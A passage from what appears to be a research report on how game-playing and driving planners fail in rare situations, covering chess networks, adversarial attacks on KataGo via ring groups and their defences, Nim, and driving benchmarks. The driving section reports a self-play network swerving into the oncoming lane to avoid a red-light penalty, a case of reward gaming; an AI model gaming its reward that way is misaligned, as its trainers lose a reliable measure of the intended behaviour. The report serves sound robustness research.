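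Lichess selects puzzles in which every move other than the solution is clearly worse, apart from alternative checkmates, so the two puzzle sets give the fairest comparison in the table. The difference between 70.5% and 67.7% is within sampling error for 1,000 puzzles each. The share solved from start to finish fell a little more, from 58.8% to 54.7%, although the unusual puzzles were slightly shorter. Removing 0.43% of the training data therefore did little harm to the network's tactics on the kind of board removed.

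The drop to about 30% on ordinary positions with promoted pieces is harder to interpret. A player with three queens is often winning easily and has many good moves. These positions also come late in the game, so they differ from the average test position in other ways besides the promoted pieces.

The top-ten score is almost uninformative on the starting positions. At most 20 moves are legal there, and Mészáros and colleagues note that neither Stockfish nor the network moves a pawn one square, which leaves at most 12. A random choice among 12 moves would be in the top ten 83% of the time. How often the network matches Stockfish's first choice is more informative, since it does so 22.7% of the time, nearly three times the 8% expected by chance.

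The crowded boards have the opposite problem. A board with nine knights and three rooks offers roughly 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.4% of the time and be in its top ten about 14% of the time. The network scored 2.0% and 13.8%. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it failed to adapt its strategy. It evidently did not find Stockfish's preferred moves, but White's advantage is so large that many of the network's moves may still have been winning. A better test would measure how much each move lowers the chance of winning, or play the positions to the end.

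### Chess960 and Horde

Judging a network by the results of complete games avoids the problem of matching Stockfish's choice of move. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, with 100 games between each pair of players. The network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Its ratings imply a score of about 66% against level-2 Stockfish in standard chess but only 33% in Chess960.

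This happened even though full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network never had to play the shuffled opening, where the positions are least familiar.

The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. It came last against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program that supports chess variants, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. About 96% of its moves were legal. It may have done better as Black because capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, although capturing all of them is not a goal there.

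Results on Lichess, against a mixture of people and programs, were different.

| Variant | Lichess rating | Share of players rated lower |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, very fast games | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 1178 | 8.4% |

The network lost little ground in Chess960 against human opponents. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the shuffled start hurts them too, while Stockfish searches the same way from any position. However, the researchers could not control who played against the network, and each variant has its own pool of players.

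The drop was much bigger in an earlier test. The smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960, where it played against other programs. That network had only 9 million parameters and played its own openings.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for a cause inside the original 270-million-parameter network. They trained probes on standard positions to detect six concepts from chess teaching, then tested them on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts (well-placed knights) and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes learned from standard positions, so the network may represent the same concepts in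 Chess960 in a form that they miss.

### What search adds

In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's policy network alone had a rating of 2292 and solved 88.6% of the puzzles. With a search of 400 simulations per move, Leela's rating was 2858 and it solved 99.6%. At a gap of 566 points, the version with search would be expected to score about 96% against the policy network alone. Full engines with more time are stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, but these come from a different rating list and are not directly comparable with the tournament ratings.

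Search also corrects the network's excessive preference for safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had been in the training data, the network would have learned to play the sacrifice. In normal play, Leela also finds the solution if it searches long enough. It takes longer than it would if the second-to-last layer guided the search, because the final output directs the search towards safer moves first.

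Newer puzzle collections are even less like ordinary play. For *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), researchers trained networks on 4 million Lichess puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to favour the kinds they wanted. They selected a small collection from about 4 million generated positions. Some of the selected puzzles are particularly hard for Stockfish, so search with a limited budget can miss solutions too.

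*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) includes puzzles generated by a method that does not learn from existing games. It makes random changes to positions and keeps those with the most counter-intuitive solutions, so the resulting positions often look unlike any from expert play. In one puzzle, Black must give up the queen for a bishop. Leela's network tends to reject this sort of move in its last layers, so positions found this way would make a good adversarial test for networks that play without search.

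## Go-playing networks and the positions they misjudge

Search corrects many of the mistakes that chess networks make without it. KataGo, an open-source Go program, searches before every move and plays far better than any person, but in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat it in most games, even though amateurs can beat that opponent. This opponent wins by setting up a kind of position that KataGo's network misjudges so badly that even millions of search steps often fail to correct the error.

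### Groups, liberties and capture

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so it takes four enemy stones to capture it.

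A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even if it is still on the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

The stones of a group sometimes form a closed ring, usually around a few enemy stones. The same rules apply to a ring as to any other group, but large rings are rare in normal play.

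### Learning from games against itself

KataGo learns by *self-play*, in the style of AlphaZero. Its network outputs a policy and a value, here the estimated chance of winning. Both guide a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition counts as a *visit*. At every step down the tree, the search follows the move *c* with the highest score:

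*V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))*

For a move *c*, *V(c)* is the average value of the positions examined after it, *P(c)* is its probability under the policy, *n(c)* is its number of visits, *N* is the total number of visits for all moves, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search picks the move that is best for the opponent.

Here is an invented example after 100 visits, with α set to 1.

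| Move | Policy | Average value | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.60 | 79 | 0.66 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 20 | 0.64 |
| C | 1% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 |

The search follows A next. If the average values stay the same, it will not try C again until it has made about 600 visits. If C is the winning move but the win only appears many moves later, the search may never reach it.

As with Leela's chess network, training moves the policy towards each move's share of the search visits and the value towards the game's result. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better training targets. The AlphaZero-style baseline in classical planning struggled to reach distant goals, but every game of Go has a winner, so the network always has a result to learn from.

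The drawback is that the training positions come from the network's own games. If the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe, then in self-play the side that could attack the group misjudges it too and plays elsewhere, so few games expose the error. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical training has no such guarantee.

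Go programs had gaps of this kind before anyone deliberately attacked them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes several that KataGo's developer, David Wu, repaired by hand. For one very complicated opening, Wu added a large collection of positions to the training games. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a later network trained without that collection seems to have shown the same weakness against a professional.

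### An opponent trained against a frozen network

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second network, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. It used tree search, and on KataGo's turns the search drew moves from KataGo's policy. The adversary trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against KataGo with increasing amounts of search.

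The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then blocked early passing and trained a second adversary, which found the ring groups using about 14% as much computing as it took to train KataGo.

In a typical game, the adversary places four stones in a square that looks dead. KataGo surrounds them, and its surrounding stones join into a ring. Meanwhile, over more than 100 moves, the adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. Until move 189 of one game, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

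| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last rate comes from only 50 games, so the true value could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

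The adversary ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, a Go server. Its wins against KataGo therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo, not from greater skill.

### Other programs, and a person playing alone

The same adversary, with no further training, won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

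Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned its method. Without computer help during play, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several more programs.

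The weakness was partly known already. Wu, posting as lightvector in the online discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, dates its discovery to about 2020 or 2021 and recalls finding it in other programs too. But nobody had shown that an opponent could bring about such positions in game after game.

### Why rings cause trouble

There is good evidence that the ring shape itself matters. When Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones so that a ring was no longer closed, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports the same effect across many positions, even when the enemy stones inside remain surrounded.

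The researchers also compared the network's activations on closed and broken rings. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. But the error may arise several layers earlier, and they did not alter these channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. The evidence is therefore weaker than that from the causal interventions on the Sokoban network.

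It is not yet known why the network misjudges rings. Wu's hypothesis is that information travels around the loop and the network cannot detect when it has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties several times. In a toy version, a ring of 12 stones has only two liberties. At each step, each stone's count becomes the previous count of the stone behind it plus its own liberties. After 12 steps, every stone has the correct total of two. In a straight line the count would stop growing at the end, but in a ring it reaches four after 24 steps and six after 36, so the group looks safe.

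KataGo receives some liberty counts as inputs, so the real error must be subtler. The network might double-count something it has to compute, such as the liberties a group could gain later.

### How far more search repairs the error

Search can find the right move even when the network misjudges the current position, provided it reaches positions close enough to the capture for the network to judge them correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, Pelrine found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and the team then reran the search with more visits.

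| Visits | Positions where the search chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More search clearly helps against an existing trap, but a trained adversary can respond with deeper ones. Against the earlier version of the adversary, KataGo made the decisive mistake an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When the fully trained adversary beat KataGo searching with 10 million visits, the mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. If the search has to consider five plausible moves at each turn, two more moves multiply the number of continuations by 25.

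The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits per move instead. It still chose a losing move in all five.

### Three defences

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. Self-play started 0.08% of games from these positions at first, and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games in a test against KataGo with search. But after more training against the repaired network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

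In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after Wu had trained KataGo on many more such positions. They also tested two defences of their own. They wanted a program that would not make blunders a person would avoid, and that no attacker could beat with only a little computation.

*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a newly trained adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits. Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training set. Another adversary then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, using a larger, more elongated ring.

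One adversary exploited a different weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo lost 91% of games at 512 visits, even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. This attack worked less well against deeper search than the ring attack did.

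The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo partly against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the adversary it was training on. But the ninth adversary still beat the final network in 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A new adversary from outside the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks that take little compute less effective against deep search, but did not stop them when KataGo used fewer visits.

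Each round of defence seems to have taught the network about particular rings rather than rings in general. The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, but the network's defences did not carry over well from one kind of ring to another.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch by self-play. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, and Wu had suggested that this encouraged local rules that break down on large groups. With enough search, the transformer reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary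 won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The weakness can therefore occur without convolution, which leaves self-play as a likely cause. This is an inference by elimination, since nobody has trained an equally strong Go network in a different way and shown that it handles rings. A much deeper transformer might also do better. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods from poker and Stratego programs that aim directly for strategies no opponent can exploit.

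The fresh adversary needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the network it attacked. Over the nine rounds, however, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. A way to generate varied attacks with less computing would therefore make repeated defence much more practical.

KataGo switched to transformers in summer 2026. AI Sensei, an online service for analysing Go games, adopted the strongest of the new networks and reports significantly stronger analysis, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It is not yet known whether these networks still misjudge rings. The 2024 experiment is a reason not to assume that the new architecture fixed the problem, though the new networks are much stronger than the transformer in that experiment.

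### Nim, where one counter changes everything

KataGo plays Go superbly but misjudges a rare shape. In Nim, a much simpler game, a network trained by self-play can fail to learn the basic rule for winning. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing each heap's size in binary and counting the ones in each column shows who is winning.

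| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones in column | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. Here, removing the whole heap of nine leaves counts of 0, 2, 2 and 4.

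Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that parity (whether a count is odd or even) is hard for neural networks to learn because partial information is useless. Someone who sees most of a Go board can usually make a good guess about who is ahead, but seeing all but one heap in Nim may reveal nothing about who is winning. A network that has learned part of the rule gets no reward, and early self-play games also give it many wrong results to learn from.

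An AlphaZero-style program was trained on boards with five, six and seven heaps, and its value network was tested on how often it correctly identified the winning side.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the network did no better than chance, and its policy was close to random. Its rating against its own earlier versions still rose for over 400 rounds of training before levelling off, so this kind of rating can improve without the network learning the rule.

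Search did not reliably make up for this. In one five-heap position (1, 3, 5, 5 and 9), the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the policy gave 97.4% probability to taking eight. Judging by the reported share of visits, the search tried the winning move only about nine times in over 4 million simulations. In a six-heap position where the policy also favoured a wrong move, but less strongly, the search found the winning move and gave it 99% of visits after 4 million simulations.

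Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether parity was the cause. In the first, on five heaps, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for every position. The table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, but its values were no better. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds.

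Both results fit the parity explanation, but neither separates parity from other possible causes. The changed game is far easier in every way, and the table was tested only on the smallest board, where the network also did fairly well. The network was small, and because its input listed individual counters, it had to learn binary counting as well as parity. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that other designs might do better and do not claim that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim.

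### Rare in training, common against an opponent

People who use KataGo to review ordinary games can reasonably ignore ring groups, because they will seldom meet one and KataGo's advice is still excellent.

The rarity of a position does not protect a network from an opponent who is trying to win, because the opponent can make that position common. The adversary playing KataGo does this from an empty board, using only legal moves. Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, from an *expert*, which finds the right move in every legal position. A champion can have large gaps in its knowledge if it can steer the game away from them. KataGo does not meet even the weaker standard of a champion, because it cannot stop the adversary from steering the game towards the gap.

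Nim is harder to call a corner case, because parity decides who is winning throughout the game. But few practical problems depend so completely on every detail, so the Nim result is better evidence of what networks struggle to learn than of how often a capable planner will fail.

Average strength does have some bearing on the worst case. Deeper search lowered the adversaries' win rates, and new attacks took more compute to train once the defences were in place. But KataGo's strength did not indicate where it would fail or how badly. Thousands of people, including professionals, had used the program for years, yet its defeats by the original adversary began only when researchers trained a network to look for ways to beat it. After each repair, KataGo did very well in tests against the old adversary, and its remaining weaknesses appeared only when the researchers trained a new one.

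## Driving and robot-arm planners in rare situations

Roadworks, crashed vehicles and pedestrians stepping out from behind a bus make up a tiny share of recorded driving, but they all turn up sooner or later. They arise in ordinary driving, whereas a Go program meets its worst positions when an opponent steers the game towards them. Networks trained to imitate human drivers performed poorly in these rare scenes. By 2026, the best results in simulation came from small networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the top one had been trained on the kinds of rare scene used in the test. Robot-arm planners have similar trouble with unfamiliar clutter, but an arm can usually check its plan before it moves.

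### What a driving planner outputs

Most driving planners receive a ready-made description of the scene: a map of the lanes, a route, and the position, size and speed of each nearby road user. Some output an acceleration and a steering angle, typically ten times a second. Others output a trajectory, a list of positions for the next few seconds, which a simple controller then follows. Either way, the planner soon runs again on the new situation. *End-to-end* planners receive camera images instead of the ready-made description, so they also have to work out what is on the road.

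### How small errors compound

The simplest form of imitation learning, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict what a human driver did in each recorded situation. People rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. If the network steers slightly wrong, its next action is likely to be worse.

Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar situations. In the worst case, it never recovers from the first mistake, and every later step is wrong too. A mistake at the first of *T* steps then produces *T* wrong steps, a mistake at the second produces *T* − 1, and so on. For small ε, the expected number is about

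*ε · T + ε · (T − 1) + … + ε · 1 ≈ εT²/2*

This is why the expected extra cost can grow as εT². If the network could recover within *u* steps, the extra cost would be about *u*εT. The table compares the two cases for a network that acts ten times a second and makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000.

| Length of drive | Expected wrong steps, recovering within 10 steps | Expected wrong steps, never recovering |
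|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 4.9 |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 18.8 |
| 40 seconds | 4 | 70.5 |

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second. Rare scenes make this worse by raising ε. A network that makes one mistake in 100 steps and never recovers spends 37 of the 100 steps in a ten-second drive doing the wrong thing. Real driving usually goes better than this worst case because many small errors are harmless.

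Correction data can bring the growth in errors back to linear. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the network drives, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the network also trains on those labels, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning also trains the network on situations it has reached itself, and a mistake that leads to a crash lowers the reward. This removes behavioural cloning's mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the network reaches, but it doesn't guarantee linear growth, because the network can still meet a situation it never tried.

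### Adding a reward to imitation

Waymo tested how much this matters in hard scenes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their method trains one network to maximise

*expected total reward + λ · average log π(a | s)*

The first term comes from the network's own driving in simulation. The second encourages it to give a high probability π to the action *a* that the human driver took in situation *s*, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The reward covers only safety. For example, the penalty starts at one metre, so a car 0.4 metres from another vehicle loses 0.6 points.

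To rank the segments by difficulty, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in each one. The table shows the share of segments in which each network, after training on the hardest 10%, hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 98% |
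| Imitation in simulation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 88% |

Behavioural cloning's failure rate more than doubled from the easiest column to the hardest, while the rate for reinforcement learning alone rose only slightly. Combining imitation and reward gave the lowest rate in all three columns, 38% below the better imitation method on the hardest segments. But on a separate, unfiltered test set, imitation in simulation did about as well (2.5% against 2.8%).

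Some of the extra safety probably came from driving a shorter distance, since the combined network covered only 88% of the route. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

The other cars also replayed their recorded movements regardless of what the network did, so a network could fail the test by driving sensibly but differently from the recording. In a sample of 40 failures for each method, a replayed vehicle ran into the combined network's car in 15 cases, compared with six for imitation in simulation.

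### Hand-written rules on ordinary roads

nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs, lets the other cars react. Most of them follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe distance in a lane:

*acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g₀/g)²]*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v₀* its preferred speed, *g* the gap to the car in front, *g₀* its desired gap and *a* its maximum acceleration. At 10 metres per second, with a preferred speed of 15 and a desired gap of 20 metres, the car accelerates at 0.55*a* when the gap is 40 metres and brakes at 3.2*a* when the gap is 10 metres.

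In 2023, Dauner and colleagues built a planner called PDM-Closed from such rules, and it won that year's nuPlan competition. It generates 15 candidate trajectories that follow the lane at different speeds and small sideways offsets. It then simulates each for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps a constant speed, and picks the one that scores best on safety, progress and comfort. On val14, a standard set of ordinary nuPlan scenes, it scored 92 out of 100, while the learned planners in the comparison below scored between 50 and 75.

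PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so its score of 92 on val14 suggests that val14 seldom requires lane changes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the 51 val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them, a simulation problem caused the low score, for example because the car was off the road at the start or another vehicle ran a red light.

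They then built interPlan, a set of 80 scenes made by adding obstacles, people or new destinations to nuPlan recordings. A planner that causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for that scene. None of the planners had trained on these scenes. Here are the results for PDM-Closed and two networks trained on human driving.

| Scene | PDM-Closed | DTPP | GameFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
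| Construction zone | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Accident site | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Edging around a parked car | 74 | 10 | 0 |
| Overtaking in the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane changes (average of three traffic densities) | 62 | 37 | 14 |
| Overall | 42 | 25 | 11 |
| Ordinary scenes (val14) | 92 | 73 | 75 |

Even the score of 42 overstates PDM-Closed's performance. In the lane-change scenes, it never reached the required lane but still scored 62 for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one. Those scenes account for more than half of its overall score. By 2024, neither rule-based nor learned planners had generalised to rare scenes. The rule-based planners had no manoeuvre for many of them, and the learned planners were not robust even when a suitable manoeuvre was available.

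### Learning to drive from self-play

Self-play had removed the need for human examples in board games. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple tried the same for driving. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 simulations at once on synthetic maps, each with up to 150 road users. One network with six million parameters controlled all of the road users. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimated the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, which makes the total under $8,000.

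As in Go, self-play can fail to expose a network's mistakes. GIGAFLOW counters this by giving every road user its own randomly weighted reward. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few may drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights for the car it controls but not those for the others, so it has to cope with drivers it cannot predict. Training also discards up to 80% of the data, mostly routine driving that the network has little left to learn from.

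The network was trained without human driving data or any of the three benchmarks, and it beat the best specialised planner on each benchmark. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged five of them to be both avoidable and the network's fault. Each scene is shorter than 100 metres, so together they cover at most about 4,400 kilometres. Even no collisions over that distance would show only that crashes happen less than once in about 1,500 kilometres, by the calculation for rare failures in the first section.

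In GIGAFLOW's own simulator, the trained network averaged over three million kilometres between incidents. Comparing this with the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash means little, because every other driver in the simulation was the same network, set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training.

### Unfamiliar drivers and loopholes in the rules

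In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained planners by self-play without GIGAFLOW's variety, using one fixed reward, and tested them in dense, interactive scenes. A planner almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars and did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps.

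The overall scores are weaker evidence of overfitting. The planner's score fell from 59 among its own copies to 45 among IDM cars, but PDM-Closed's score also fell, from 29 to 24, although it had not been trained against other cars. The copies therefore seem to be easier for any planner to drive among. The planner was also trained for only a tenth as long as GIGAFLOW's network, which mastered many of its skills in the last nine-tenths of its training. The study therefore shows that more self-play of this kind did not help up to that point, but not whether ten times more would.

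Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to follow GIGAFLOW's recipe on a map of Tartu, Estonia, training two networks with about 600,000 parameters each. On the standard test routes in CARLA, a simulator with synthetic towns, the networks scored 29 and 30, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. The better driver of the two, a transformer, completed 84% of its routes and collided with other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did. Its low score came largely from running red lights and stop signs.

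The researchers reviewed 110 of its red-light violations. In about 84%, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which CARLA penalises but their own simulator did not. In the rest, the network swerved into the oncoming lane to drive around the stop line. Training penalised cars for crossing the line on red, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so driving around it avoided the penalty. Like the CoinRun agent, the network had become skilful at something slightly different from what its trainers wanted.

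This was not a strict replication, because the networks were a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and the transformer trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. The result still shows how much a planner's score can depend on where a simulator sets a boundary.

### Practising the rare scenes

The network with the highest interPlan score encountered many roadworks and accidents in training. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) filled real maps with parked cars, crashed vehicles, traffic cones, jaywalkers and cars driven by hand-written rules. The network has 3.5 million parameters and learned from rewards alone.

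| Planner | Method | Ordinary scenes (val14) | Rare scenes (interPlan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Self-play, fixed reward | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, 15 candidates | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM | Rules, 60 candidates | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play, varied rewards | 93.8 | Not reported |
| TerraZero | Self-play, varied rewards and rare scenes | 94.2 | 70.9 |

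The val14 column no longer separates good planners from each other. Replaying what the human driver did scores only 82, presumably because the simulated traffic no longer matches the traffic the driver was reacting to, so a planner can score higher without driving better than the human.

TerraZero is clearly ahead on interPlan, but Wu and colleagues point out that the scenes resemble those it trained on, so for this network they are not rare in the sense used in this report. The result is good evidence that a small network can learn to handle roadworks and accidents if its training includes enough of them. It is much weaker evidence about how the network would handle a hazard that nobody thought to simulate. The rule-based SPDM gained over 20 points just from examining 60 candidate trajectories instead of 15, so a wider search can also help with scenes that a planner has never encountered.

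A better test of unfamiliar conditions came from Singapore, where people drive on the left. A TerraZero network trained only on American maps, with right-hand traffic, drove there about as realistically as one whose training had included Singapore (realism scores of 0.747 and 0.748). It had apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes rather than to keep right.

On a larger set of 335 interPlan scenes, TerraZero scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions that would be its fault but only 67.1 for progress along the route. It fails more often by not getting through than by hitting something. Such tests will need new scenes to stay unfamiliar, and *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds 80, built from ten starting situations and eight kinds of interaction.

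### What the simulations leave out

GIGAFLOW and TerraZero both receive the positions of other vehicles directly, so neither has to detect other road users, such as a cyclist in the rain. TerraZero also needs a detailed map, and its simulator only approximates how tyres and suspension behave. Such physical details can matter a great deal. The Tartu networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA until their training included random, hidden changes in how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration.

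Simulated drivers can also develop habits that people do not have. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) therefore adds a little recorded human driving to self-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) instead adapts a planner by self-play on a map of the new city.

Perception is harder to add, because learning from images by trial and reward takes far more experience. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) avoids this by using a version of DAgger, the correction method described above. It reports that the learned skill transfers to real camera images after a small adjustment to the network's perception.

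### Reasoning about rare scenes from camera images

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of real rare scenes that Waymo has released for testing end-to-end planners. It has 4,021 segments of up to 20 seconds each, filmed by eight cameras, with scenes that include animals on the road, flooding, and cyclists losing control. In a trial of the selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic filters kept 0.1% and human reviewers then cut that to 0.03%.

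A planner sees the scene and predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. Human experts have rated three possible paths out of 10, and the planner gets the rating of the path it matches. If it strays outside a permitted zone around that path, its score falls quickly:

*score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)*

Here *d* is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, and the formula applies when *d* is above 1. For a fast-moving car, the permitted sideways distance after five seconds is 1.8 metres. A prediction 2.16 metres from a path rated 8 has a *d* of 1.2 and scores 5.0. The final score never falls below 4.

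Three of the 2025 entries described in the paper use a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a path. One of them, Poutine, had the best score of the 2025 entries described, at 7.99, and the other two scored 7.74 and 7.56. Two diffusion models, which generate a path by refining random noise and do not reason in words, scored 7.78 and 7.72, so reasoning alone does not explain Poutine's lead. Poutine was the only one of the three reasoning models whose reinforcement learning used the benchmark's score as the reward. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, likewise finds that results vary more among language-based models than among those without language.

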